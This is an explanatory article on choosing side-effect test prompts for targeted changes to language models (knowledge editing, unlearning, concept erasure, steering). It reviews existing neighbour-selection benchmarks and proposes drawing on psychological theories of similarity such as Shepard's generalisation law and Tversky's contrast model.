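# Using human similarity judgments to choose side-effect tests for targeted changes to AI models

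## What is a side-effect test set?

A side-effect test set is a list of prompts that researchers give an AI model before and after changing one part of it, to check that the rest has stayed the same. The change might correct an outdated fact, remove the model's knowledge of one subject, or make its answers shorter. Such changes tend to affect other things the model knows or does. For example, removing a language model's knowledge of violins may also make it answer questions about cellos incorrectly, which researchers will discover only if they ask about cellos.

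Testers mostly pick the questions by hand, have another model write them, or take whatever a dataset offers. Psychologists have spent decades measuring which things people find alike, and their theories and data might give testers a better basis for choosing questions than what seems sensible. This is still a proposal, as no published study appears to have chosen a side-effect test set from human similarity data and compared it with sets chosen in other ways.

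### Four kinds of targeted intervention

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and different pieces of knowledge share the same weights. A targeted intervention is meant to change one piece of that knowledge or behaviour, the *target*, without retraining the whole model. There are four main kinds of targeted intervention.

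*Knowledge editing* rewrites a fact. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) represents an edit as a subject, a relation and an object that changes: (president of the USA, is, Trump → Biden). Some methods adjust a small share of the model's weights, while others leave the weights unchanged and store the new fact in an external memory.

*Unlearning* usually starts from a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it must keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster while trying to preserve the models' knowledge of the space shuttle itself. Su (2026) notes in *PreUnlearn* that the boundary between what to forget and what to retain is often unclear, because the two may be entangled in the model.

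*Concept erasure* aims to remove a whole subject from a model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Ideally, the model's accuracy on questions about the concept drops to chance (25% for questions with four options) and its other knowledge doesn't change. Concepts are also erased from image generators. In one example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), erasing "red car" also affected the model's pictures of red buses.

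*Steering* leaves the weights untouched and interferes while the model is running. As text passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, describe the intervention as

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v,$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is a direction associated with the behaviour, $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the typical scale of that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They find $v$ by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. Across 67 behaviours and three models, between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically moved 22 to 33 others. The median size was modest, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

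The four kinds overlap. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts erasure as a form of editing, alongside inserting and modifying knowledge. Removing violins from a model is closest to concept erasure, but an engineer could also attempt it as unlearning, with violin articles as the forget set.

### What should stay the same

The ideal has much the same form in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues state it as two conditions. If $f$ is the original model, $f^*$ the changed one and $k$ the target, then

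$$f^*(k) \neq f(k), \qquad f^*(k') = f(k') \ \text{ for every } k' \neq k.$$

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) gives the equivalent pair of conditions for concept erasure. *Locality*, which many papers call specificity, is how fully the second condition holds.

The second condition is too strict if read literally, because an edit that changes who the model says is US president should also change its answer about the First Lady. Here, a *side effect* is a change that the intervention was not meant to cause and that its purpose does not require. If the intervention is meant to make a model forget about violins, forgetting the name Stradivari might be necessary, but forgetting how many strings a cello has would be a side effect.

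Most work measures side effects by comparing the changed model with the original. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) instead uses a model retrained without the forget set, and counts as collateral forgetting only the losses that retraining would have avoided. This is arguably fairer, since a model made to forget violins may have learned some of what it knew about cellos from texts about violins. But editing and unlearning exist largely because retraining a large model costs so much, so the comparison usually has to be with the original.

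A *neighbour* is an item close to the target by some stated measure. The idea goes back at least to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which measured specificity on "nearby subjects", meaning other subjects for which the original answer is still true. If the edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, other Paris landmarks are neighbours in this sense. Sharing an answer is a rather specific measure of closeness, and others are possible.

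### Why the list is always a sample

Nobody can check the second condition in full. Wang and colleagues define locality as the expected agreement between the two models over all inputs outside the target, but this space may be infinite, so they note that researchers have to fix a range of inputs beforehand. Peleg and colleagues point out that the facts to forget form a finite list, whereas the knowledge to retain is everything else the model knows, which "cannot be enumerated". Saha and colleagues, working with images, define the set to preserve as every other concept, but they test on 5,056 prompts built from 79 everyday objects and a few sizes, colours and materials.

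Testers can't sample at random from all the facts a model can recall, because no complete list of them exists. A random sample would also be a weak test if the damage is concentrated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can answer ten million factual questions and that removing what it has learned about violins spoils 200 of them. A random sample of a thousand questions would have about a 2% chance of including any of the spoiled ones. Testers therefore choose questions about topics near the target, where they expect damage. This is sensible, but their choice of neighbours is a guess about where the damage lies, and a good result is much stronger evidence about the topics they tested than about those they didn't think to include.

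Each item also stands for many possible wordings. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used a method called ROME to edit facts in the model GPT-J. They counted how often the model still ranked the right answer to a neighbouring question above the answer that the edit had introduced. The edited model did so 79% of the time, against 83% for the unedited model. When they put a statement of the edit in front of each question, the edited model fell to 33% and the unedited model to 63%. Some of the drop therefore comes from the distracting sentence, but the gap between the models grew from 4 percentage points to 30, so most of the damage from the edit had not shown up under the plainer wording.

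### How to score a neighbour

Let $N$ be a test set of $n$ prompts, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The most familiar score is the loss of accuracy, where $y_x$ is the correct answer to prompt $x$:

$$\text{accuracy loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y_x]-\mathbb{1}[f^*(x)=y_x]\Big).$$

It is easy to understand, and it has a blind spot. If the original model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and the changed model gets the *other* 50 right, the loss is zero although every answer has changed. The second score does away with the answer key and counts the share of unchanged answers:

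$$\text{share unchanged} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in N}\mathbb{1}[f^*(x)=f(x)].$$

This is the usual formula for locality. Wang and colleagues give it, as do Zhang and colleagues. In the example just described, locality would be 0%.

Both scores treat each answer as simply right or wrong, same or different. A language model, however, produces a probability for every token that might come next, and those probabilities can move a long way before the top answer flips. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that movement. With $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the intervention, and $w$ running over all tokens,

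$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In an invented example, a model is asked how many strings a cello has. Before the intervention, it gives "four" a probability of 0.90, and "five" and "six" 0.05 each. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The top answer is still "four", so the shift doesn't affect accuracy or the share of unchanged answers. But the KL divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and a slightly different phrasing of the question might well lead the model to answer wrongly.

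Some editing benchmarks use a narrower score than any of these, measuring only whether the model still prefers the old, correct answer to the new one that the edit put in. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a small model to place the Louvre in Rome. Afterwards, mentioning the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". A test that compares only "Paris" with "Rome" cannot detect the rise of "Vatican". Similarly, if the intervention in the violin case trains the model to reply "I don't know" about violins, and the test checks only that this reply has not spread to cellos, a model that now says people play the cello with a mallet would pass.

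Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much this matters. They made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in each of several runs, and varied the strength of the penalty that protects other knowledge by a factor of ten thousand. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the score that compares old and new answers fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of prompts with an unchanged most likely next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, and the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

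Fixed answer keys worked no better. On a common question-answering dataset, Liu and colleagues found that the unedited model's answers agreed with the key on only about a third of the questions. After editing at the usual penalty, strict accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, while the most likely next token changed on more than half of the prompts. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the edits improved the surrounding knowledge.

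KL divergence also has weaknesses. It has no upper limit, so a value of 0.37 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. It can rise because of a harmless change, such as the model now beginning its answer with "The". Liu and colleagues compute it only at the end of the question, so it can miss changes later in a long answer. It seems sensible to report KL divergence alongside the share of unchanged answers.

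### One intervention, two lists

All of these scores are averages over a list of test items, and the choice of items can affect a score more than the formula does. Suppose an engineer has removed a model's knowledge of violins and wants to know what else the model lost. The table lists seven things the engineer could ask about, with invented percentages.

| Test item | Why someone might include it | Answers unchanged (invented) |
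|---|---|---|
| cello | looks, sounds and works much like a violin | 52% |
| bow | violinists use one | 55% |
| the word "violet" | begins with the same four letters | 73% |
| orchestra | violins play in one | 80% |
| guitar | has strings, but players pluck them | 92% |
| flute | an instrument with no strings | 94% |
| hammer | has nothing much to do with violins | 99% |

Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. One picks guitar, flute and hammer, gets an average of 95%, and reports a clean removal. The other picks cello, bow and "violet", gets an average of 60%, and reports a botched one. Both choices are reasonable. The first, for example, has two other instruments and an unrelated object as a control. Adding a hundred items that behave like the hammer to the second tester's set would also hide the damage, by raising the average to about 98%.

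The items are also close to the violin in different ways. A cello resembles a violin. A bow is used with one, but questions about bows need some care, since what the model knew about violin bows may belong to the target. "Violet" is close only in spelling. Peleg and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried for unlearning the Challenger disaster, when trained without such look-alike questions, also damaged answers that merely contained the word "Challenger", such as the depth of the ocean trench called Challenger Deep. The four letters "violet" shares with "violin" may or may not be enough to cause the same problem, and this may depend on how the model splits words into tokens.

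Real interventions can produce gaps of this size. Suslik and colleagues tested RMU, an erasure method that pushes the model's internal representation of the target towards random values. A Llama model's score fell from 65.0% to 62.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, but from 79.3% to 44.9% on open-ended questions about subjects similar to the erased one. Part of that difference comes from the question format. On multiple-choice questions about similar subjects, the score fell from 92.4% to 78.0%, which is still about five times the drop on MMLU.

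Both imaginary testers reported their results honestly. To decide which list is better founded, a reader would need a reason for including cello or "violet" other than that the item happened to show damage.

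## How are test neighbours chosen today, and what do the choices miss?

Some researchers find neighbours for a side-effect test by searching a table of facts, some by following links between Wikipedia pages, and some by asking another language model for suggestions. Each method relies on a different idea of what makes two items close, which is largely why the resulting lists of neighbours differ.

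### Subjects with the same answer

CounterFact, which appeared in 2022 alongside the editing method ROME, contains 21,919 false statements for researchers to write into a model, with prompts for checking what else has changed. Its neighbours are the "nearby subjects" mentioned earlier, which share the original answer. In symbols, an edit changes the object of a fact from $o^c$ to $o^*$:

$$(s, r, o^c) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*).$$

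A neighbour is then another subject $s_n$ for which $(s_n, r, o^c)$ is true. In an example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, the edit makes the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Montesquieu's mother tongue was also French, so testers can check whether the model still gives French for him.

This rule treats two people as alike if they share a single feature, so a film star and an eighteenth-century philosopher count as neighbours because both spoke French, though they have little else in common. The rule is good at catching edits that spread from Darrieux to French speakers in general, and it needs no human judgement once a table of facts exists. But it treats all neighbours as equally close and never produces questions about Darrieux's films or her birthplace. It also doesn't work for concept erasure, where there is no single relation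 or original answer to match.

CounterFact+, the 2023 extension, keeps the same neighbours but states the edit before each prompt, on the theory that side effects are more likely to show when the edited subject has just been mentioned. This test exposed damage from ROME, which changes one layer of the network, and from MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers. A GPT-J model edited with MEMIT preferred the right answer on 82% of the original prompts, only one percentage point below the unedited model. With the edit stated first, it did so on 40%, 23 points below the unedited model on the same prompts. Adding the statement also raised the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models about fivefold for ROME and more than tenfold for MEMIT.

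The new prompts also changed which method scored highest. MEMIT led the three methods tested on GPT-J when the original CounterFact prompts were used. On CounterFact+, the highest score was 54%, from ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with a cap on how far the weights could move. The neighbours were identical, so the reversal came entirely from the wording of the questions. Fine-tuning has other weaknesses, including poorer handling of rewordings of the edited fact. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the problem with the original prompts by reading test cases by hand, which they point out doesn't scale.

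### Neighbours from embeddings and links

An embedding represents an item as a list of numbers, so that a computer can measure how close two items are. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues used embeddings to pick hard test questions for SERAC, an editing method that stores new facts in an external memory and checks whether a stored fact applies to each question. Hard questions for such a method resemble the edited one but have a different answer. Mitchell and colleagues looked for them among questions with similar embeddings, and skipped the nearest ones, which were likely to be rewordings of the edited question. This measure of similarity depends on what the embedding model learned from text, and a person still has to decide where the target ends and its neighbours begin.

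In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) instead chose neighbours using the links made by Wikipedia's editors and the page views of its readers. They wanted a model to forget everything about a famous person while remembering the people around them. For each of 20 targets, they took the people whose pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it, then selected the ten with the most page views over the previous three years. Some people were neighbours of more than one target, so there were 144 different neighbours rather than 200. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the pages, about 647 per person.

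Choi and colleagues compared models trained to retain both facts about these neighbours and general instruction-following with models trained on the general material alone. Averaged over five unlearning methods, the two groups forgot the target about equally well, but the models trained with neighbours kept much more of what they were supposed to keep. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because its questions were drawn from the same retain set as the training questions. There was little difference between the two groups' scores on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the advantage.

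Requiring links in both directions leaves out some obvious candidates. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, give the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. Varchi's page links to the Florence page, which doesn't link back. Removing a model's knowledge of Varchi might well disturb its knowledge of Florence, yet a test built on mutual links would have no question about the city. Choi and colleagues' restriction to people would also exclude Florence.

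Choosing neighbours by page views may also favour knowledge that is hard to damage. Bushipaka and colleagues found that two of their three unlearning methods had trouble removing some of the target people, and that the model had memorised these people more heavily than others. If the same holds for neighbours, the most popular pages would be the last to show a side effect, and a test limited to them would understate the damage. Adding some obscure neighbours to the list would be an easy way to check this.

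### Subjects from the same domain

People who erase whole concepts tend to test a wider range of neighbours. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) present PISCES, a method that looks for the directions in a model's weights that encode a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, and suppresses them. To check what else the model had lost, they used the general exam MMLU and a set of questions that counted as close to the erased concept because they came from similar domains.

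On a small Gemma model, all five methods tested kept a smaller share of the original model's score on the similar domains than on MMLU. PISCES kept 97.2% on MMLU and 84.1% on the similar domains. ELM, which fine-tunes the model to erase a concept, and RMU had similar results on MMLU, keeping 89.3% and 92.3%. On the similar domains, ELM kept only 53.9%, while RMU kept 77.2%.

The two tests rank the five methods in the same order, so either would identify the best one, but MMLU greatly underestimates the damage near the target. Suslik and colleagues kept this pairing of a general exam with similar-domain questions in their 2026 work on erasing 18 concepts, and they too found much larger losses close to the target.

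A single average over "similar" subjects still doesn't show how the damage is spread among them. A score of 84% could mean that the model has become slightly worse at everything in the field, or that it has lost the few subjects closest to the target and kept all the others. The second would matter much more to somebody who needed those subjects.

### Direct, indirect and syntactic neighbours

Bushipaka and colleagues sort the neighbour sets in the unlearning literature into three kinds. *Direct* neighbours have a factual connection to the target. Florence, for example, is a direct neighbour of Varchi. *Indirect* neighbours share only a context with the target, such as a profession or a historical period. For Varchi, these would be other Italian historians and humanists, such as Leonardo Bruni. *Syntactic* neighbours are questions with the same form. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic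 neighbour of the same question about Varchi, although the two men have no connection.

Direct neighbours are, roughly, things associated with the target, and indirect neighbours are things that resemble it. For the violin, Cremona would be a direct neighbour, because the city is famous for its violin makers, and the cello would be an indirect one. Syntactic neighbours are based on the question rather than its subject, so a question about how many strings a violin has would have a syntactic neighbour in one about how many legs a spider has.

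Bushipaka and colleagues tried to find out which kind of neighbour matters most for training. They made a model forget 20 little-known people while also training it on direct neighbours, indirect neighbours or an equal mix. The direct neighbours came from an existing dataset, built by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page. For the indirect neighbours, they asked a Llama model to name six people in the same line of work as each target.

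With two of the three unlearning methods, the model forgot the targets more thoroughly when trained on direct neighbours. With all three, it did better on a separate test of other knowledge when trained on indirect ones. The equal mix did not perform best overall, even though the paper's conclusion recommends a diverse set. There were about three times as many indirect questions as direct ones (1,144 against 364), so it's difficult to separate the effect of the kind of neighbour from the effect of the number of questions. Bushipaka and colleagues did not build a separate set of syntactic neighbours, so they could not say how much that kind matters.

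### The sixteen tiers of SUITE

SUITE, a July 2026 benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, covers all three kinds and also grades the neighbours by distance. It has four topics for a model to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, Peleg and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro list subjects in up to 16 tiers, from the nearest to the most remote, and then checked the results by hand. Each tier has 25 test questions.

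For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 is the space shuttle Challenger itself, apart from the disaster. Tier 1 is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, and tier 2 is the Apollo 1 fire. More distant subjects include the Hindenburg (tier 8), the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (tier 10) and the International Space Station (tier 15). Tiers 11 to 15 never appear in training, so they test whether protection extends beyond the subjects used there.

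There are three further sets of questions. Syntactic questions copy the form of a question about the target, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Lexical questions use a word from the target in another sense, such as "Challenger" as the name of a Dodge car. The third set tests general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

Peleg and colleagues imitated an older dataset, LKF, to find out what an ordinary test would overlook. They trained a small Llama model to forget the disaster and to retain facts from tiers 1 to 5 only, then tested it on all of SUITE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their six methods: RMU; NPO, which makes the original answers about the target less probable; and JensUn++, which they developed to teach the model to refuse.

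| Test questions | Before | NPO | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle itself (tier 0) | 44.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 1 to 5 | 36.0 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Same form, other subject | 36.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Same word, other meaning | 70.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 |

After NPO, the model's general knowledge score fell by one point, but the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers in tiers 1 to 5 and nearly two thirds of its correct answers about the shuttle. Four of the six methods left the model unable to answer any question about the shuttle. Three of those four kept the general knowledge score within two points of its original level, so a tester who asked only general questions would have passed them.

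An LKF-style test would have been misleading for NPO. Such a test rewords the retained training questions, and the model's score on these rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. Its score on new questions about the same five subjects fell by 15 points. The model had apparently learned the answers it was trained on and lost others on the same subjects. Testers therefore need neighbouring questions that the model hasn't been trained on, even when they have chosen the right subjects.

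The damage to the lexical questions could depend on a single capital letter. Peleg and colleagues closely examined ten of these questions, and after RMU the model answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, the model gave plausible answers again, although many were wrong. People asked to name things similar to a space disaster would be unlikely to suggest a capital letter or a sprinter's finishing time.

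The losses after NPO shrink steadily from tier 0 outwards, but a later experiment didn't show this pattern. Peleg and colleagues had the Llama model forget all four topics one after another, this time with SUITE's own training questions. After NPO, scores on the subjects around the Salem witch trials fell from 42.0% to 28.0% in tiers 1 to 10, and from 42.4% to 25.6% in tiers 11 to 15, so the drop was at least as large for distant subjects as for near ones. Forgetting the other three topics may have caused some of these losses, which makes the result weak evidence about the effect of distance from Salem.

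Each tier also has only 25 questions, which is too few to compare tiers one by one. A score near 40% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. In tier 0, correct answers fell from eleven (44%) to four (16%). Combining tiers gives more reliable results, since tiers 1 to 5 together have 125 questions.

### What a tier number means

These lists reveal damage that general exams miss, and they take little work to make. A database can supply CounterFact's neighbours, and a language model can write hundreds of questions for a person to check. Any of these lists is much better than MMLU alone for finding out whether an intervention has caused serious damage close to its target.

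It is harder to say what "nearby" means in the results. SUITE's tiers are the most careful attempt, but they only give an order, so we can't tell whether the step from tier 1 to tier 2 is as large as the one from tier 9 to tier 10. CounterFact and Opt-Out don't rank neighbours at all, since an item either qualifies as a neighbour or doesn't.

The order is debatable. For the Challenger disaster, Chernobyl is in tier 3, ahead of Apollo 13 (tier 4) and the test flights of another space shuttle, Enterprise (tier 6). Chernobyl had nothing to do with space travel, but it was also a disaster in 1986. Three Mile Island, a nuclear accident in 1979, is in tier 13. Three other tiers contain events of 1986 that weren't disasters: Voyager 2's flyby of Uranus, the launch of the first part of the Mir space station, and the return of Halley's Comet. The order seems to mix the kind of event, its connection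 with space and its date, and another author could reasonably have weighed these differently. For the Salem trials, places that share the name are in tier 2, ahead of seventeenth-century colonial America, where the trials took place.

This makes it risky to compare distances between targets. Tier 5 for the Challenger disaster is the Uranus flyby, but tier 5 for Britney Spears's conservatorship is the conservatorship of Amanda Bynes, another performer who became famous young. The second pair looks much closer than the first. A method that protected everything from tier 5 outwards in both cases would have done something much harder for Spears. The tier numbers don't show this difference, so a developer couldn't use them to set a common standard, such as requiring that no subject beyond a certain distance lose more than 2% of its correct answers.

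The lists also depend on who or what wrote them. Bushipaka and colleagues used a Llama model to suggest neighbours for another Llama model, assuming that the two had learned similar things, which they acknowledge limits how far their findings generalise. Peleg and colleagues note that their tiers came from Gemini, with human corrections, rather than from the models they tested. They suggest that someone working on a single model could prompt that model for the relevant subjects. This might bring the list closer to how the model organises its knowledge, but scores would be harder to compare because each model would have its own list.

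Peleg and colleagues recruited 14 people to check their automatic judge of the models' answers. The judge and the people disagreed about whether an answer was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases. Their paper describes no such study for the order of the tiers. A volunteer could sort 16 subjects by closeness to the Challenger disaster in a few minutes, but might well ask whether to go by date, kind of event or something else.

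## What do psychologists mean by similarity?

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over what similarity means. Psychologists have mostly treated it either as closeness in a mental space or as overlap between sets of features, and a tester's choice of theory could change which neighbours they find. Some critics also doubt that "similar" means anything definite until someone specifies in what respect. For example, a volunteer sorting disasters may need to ask whether to sort them by date or by kind.

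### Similarity as distance

A *geometric model* places each item at a point in a space, so that similar items lie close together. Researchers usually build the space by *multidimensional scaling*. They collect people's judgments of how alike the items are, then use a program to find positions whose distances fit these judgments as closely as possible. If people judge violins and violas to be alike and drums to be unlike both, the violin and the viola end up close together and the drum farther away. The researchers then try to work out what the dimensions of the space mean. One might be size and another loudness.

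The usual formula is the weighted Minkowski distance:

$$d(a,b) = \Big(\sum_{k} w_k\,|a_k-b_k|^{r}\Big)^{1/r}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the position of item $a$ on dimension $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that dimension. With $r=2$ and equal weights, this is ordinary straight-line distance, apart from its scale. With $r=1$ it is "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences, like walking along a grid of streets. City-block distance tends to fit dimensions that people can easily consider separately, such as size and shape, while straight-line distance tends to fit dimensions that blend together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

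In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky used the weights to represent attention. Attending to a dimension stretches the space in that direction, so differences along it count for more. Suppose (with invented scores) that we rate instruments from 1 to 5 for size and for how much players use a bow. The violin gets 1 for size and 5 for bowing, the cello 5 and 5, and the ukulele 1 and 1. With $r=1$ and a weight of 0.5 on each dimension, the cello and the ukulele are both at distance 2 from the violin. If people attend mostly to bowing, so that the weights become 0.8 for bowing and 0.2 for size, the cello's distance falls to 0.8 and the ukulele's rises to 3.2.

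Distance still has to be turned into similarity. In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation, which is the tendency to treat a new item like a familiar one. In suitable units, generalisation falls roughly exponentially with distance:

$$g(d) = e^{-d}.$$

This gives a similarity of 1 for identical items, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. In the example, shifting attention to bowing raises the cello's similarity from 0.14 to 0.45 and lowers the ukulele's to 0.04.

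Shepard derived the law from an argument about uncertainty. Suppose a bird learns that one berry is safe to eat. Some region of its mental space contains all the safe berries, but the bird knows only that this berry is inside it. In one dimension, if the region has length $s$ and could lie anywhere around the known berry, the chance that it also covers a berry at distance $d$ is $1-d/s$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $s$. The bird doesn't know the length either, so we average over the possible lengths. If a length $s$ has probability density $s\,e^{-s}$, the average is exactly exponential:

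$$g(d)=\int_d^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{d}{s}\Big)\,s\,e^{-s}\,ds = e^{-d}.$$

Other reasonable assumptions about the lengths give similar curves.

Experiments have supported the law. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people make up names for unfamiliar objects, and the probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. The 1991 paper *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* showed that roughly the same curve emerges in a simple neural network that represents items by their features and pairs of features. But according to *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Shepard's original version covered only generalisation from one familiar item to one new item. Unlearning 25 facts at once looks more like generalisation from many examples.

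With city-block distance, the exponential form also means that each further difference multiplies the similarity by some fraction, because $e^{-(d_1+d_2)} = e^{-d_1}e^{-d_2}$. If one difference halves the similarity, three such differences reduce it to an eighth. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, point out that this multiplicative rule agrees with experiments on how people sort things into categories.

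Using the geometric model, a tester could choose items for a side-effect test by *radius*, including everything within distance 2 of the violin, or take a fixed number of items from each of several rings around it. The inner rings should be narrow because similarity changes fastest near the target. Distances would also show how large each step is, which SUITE's tiers do not. However, multidimensional scaling leaves the unit of distance arbitrary, so a distance of 2 on a map of disasters needn't equal a distance of 2 on a map of celebrities. Anyone who wants a common standard must place both targets on one map or find another way to match the scales.

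The map itself also depends on assumptions. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) note in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that stretching or compressing distances can change the map's curvature or number of dimensions while preserving every judgment about which of two items is closer. It would be unwise to read much into small differences in radius.

### Similarity as shared features

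Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that a few dimensions may be enough to describe colours or musical tones, but that people know countries and faces by many separate features. In his *contrast model*, similarity grows with the features that two items share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of items $a$ and $b$. $A\cap B$ contains the features they share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, in the simplest case by counting them. The numbers $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part matters.

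The order of the items can affect how similar people judge them to be. When asked "how similar is $a$ to $b$?", people compare $a$, the subject, with $b$. Tversky suggested that people focus on the subject, so the features that only it has count for more, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. People would then judge an obscure item to be more similar to a prominent one than the prominent one is to the obscure one.

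Suppose that the violin has nine features. The viola shares five of them and has one of its own, while the cello shares six and has four of its own. These counts are invented, as are the values $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. The similarity of the viola to the violin is

$$S(\text{viola},\text{violin}) = 5 - 0.8\times 1 - 0.2\times 4 = 3.4,$$

but in the other direction it is

$$S(\text{violin},\text{viola}) = 5 - 0.8\times 4 - 0.2\times 1 = 1.6.$$

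| Candidate | Shared with violin | Only candidate | Only violin | Candidate to violin | Violin to candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viola | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| cello | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A tester who can check only one neighbour of the violin would choose the viola after asking "how similar is this to a violin?" but the cello after asking "how similar is a violin to this?"

With real items, researchers have to find out what the features are. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, and had another 48 rate how similar the vehicles were. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many people had listed it raised the correlation to 0.87. He hadn't used the ratings to set the weights, so this is good evidence that feature lists can predict similarity,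 at least for a small set of familiar objects.

A test set based on the contrast model would therefore start from a list of shared features. For the violin, these might include the bow, the four strings and the place in an orchestra. The list would show why each neighbour was included and suggest questions to ask. If the cello is a neighbour partly because it has four strings, the tester can ask how many strings a cello has. CounterFact's rule is an extreme case, where the original answer is the only feature that counts and differences have no weight.

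The tester would also have to choose whether to ask people how similar the target is to another item or how similar that item is to the target. Damage spreads from the target to its neighbours, but that doesn't determine which question to ask. A cautious tester could ask both and include items that score highly on either.

Even the choice between "similar" and "different" in a question can affect the answers. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and in the second, 70% chose the same pair. People knew more about the two Germanys, so they could find more similarities and more differences between them. If a tester asked only for the items *least different* from a target, the list might omit well-known neighbours that have many features of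 their own.

### Does similarity behave like distance?

The distance from $a$ to $b$ must equal the distance from $b$ to $a$. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so going from $a$ to $c$ by way of $b$ can't be shorter than going directly:

$$d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c).$$

Human judgments sometimes break both rules.

Tversky tested the first rule with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 people, 66 preferred saying that North Korea was similar to "Red China" to saying the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair, with the countries in opposite orders, and gave higher ratings on average when the more prominent country came second.

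The effect also appears when people compare letters rather than countries. In one experiment, people saw two letters flash up briefly and had to say whether they were identical. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People mistook the simpler letter for the more complex one 17.1% of the time, but made the opposite mistake only 12.4% of the time. Tversky found a similar result when he reanalysed data from an older study of Morse code. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people were more likely to call the two the same when the shorter signal came first. The reverse was true in 181.

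But the asymmetries are often small. Medin and colleagues had people rate 17 pairs, such as squirrels and mice, in both orders. The average rating of a pair changed by about one point on a 20-point scale, and some of that must be chance, since each order had only 18 raters. Later experiments found asymmetric ratings only under fairly narrow conditions. Tversky himself thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts. The gap between 3.4 and 1.6 in the viola example is probably larger than most testers would see, and the direction of the comparison would matter mainly for items near the cut-off.

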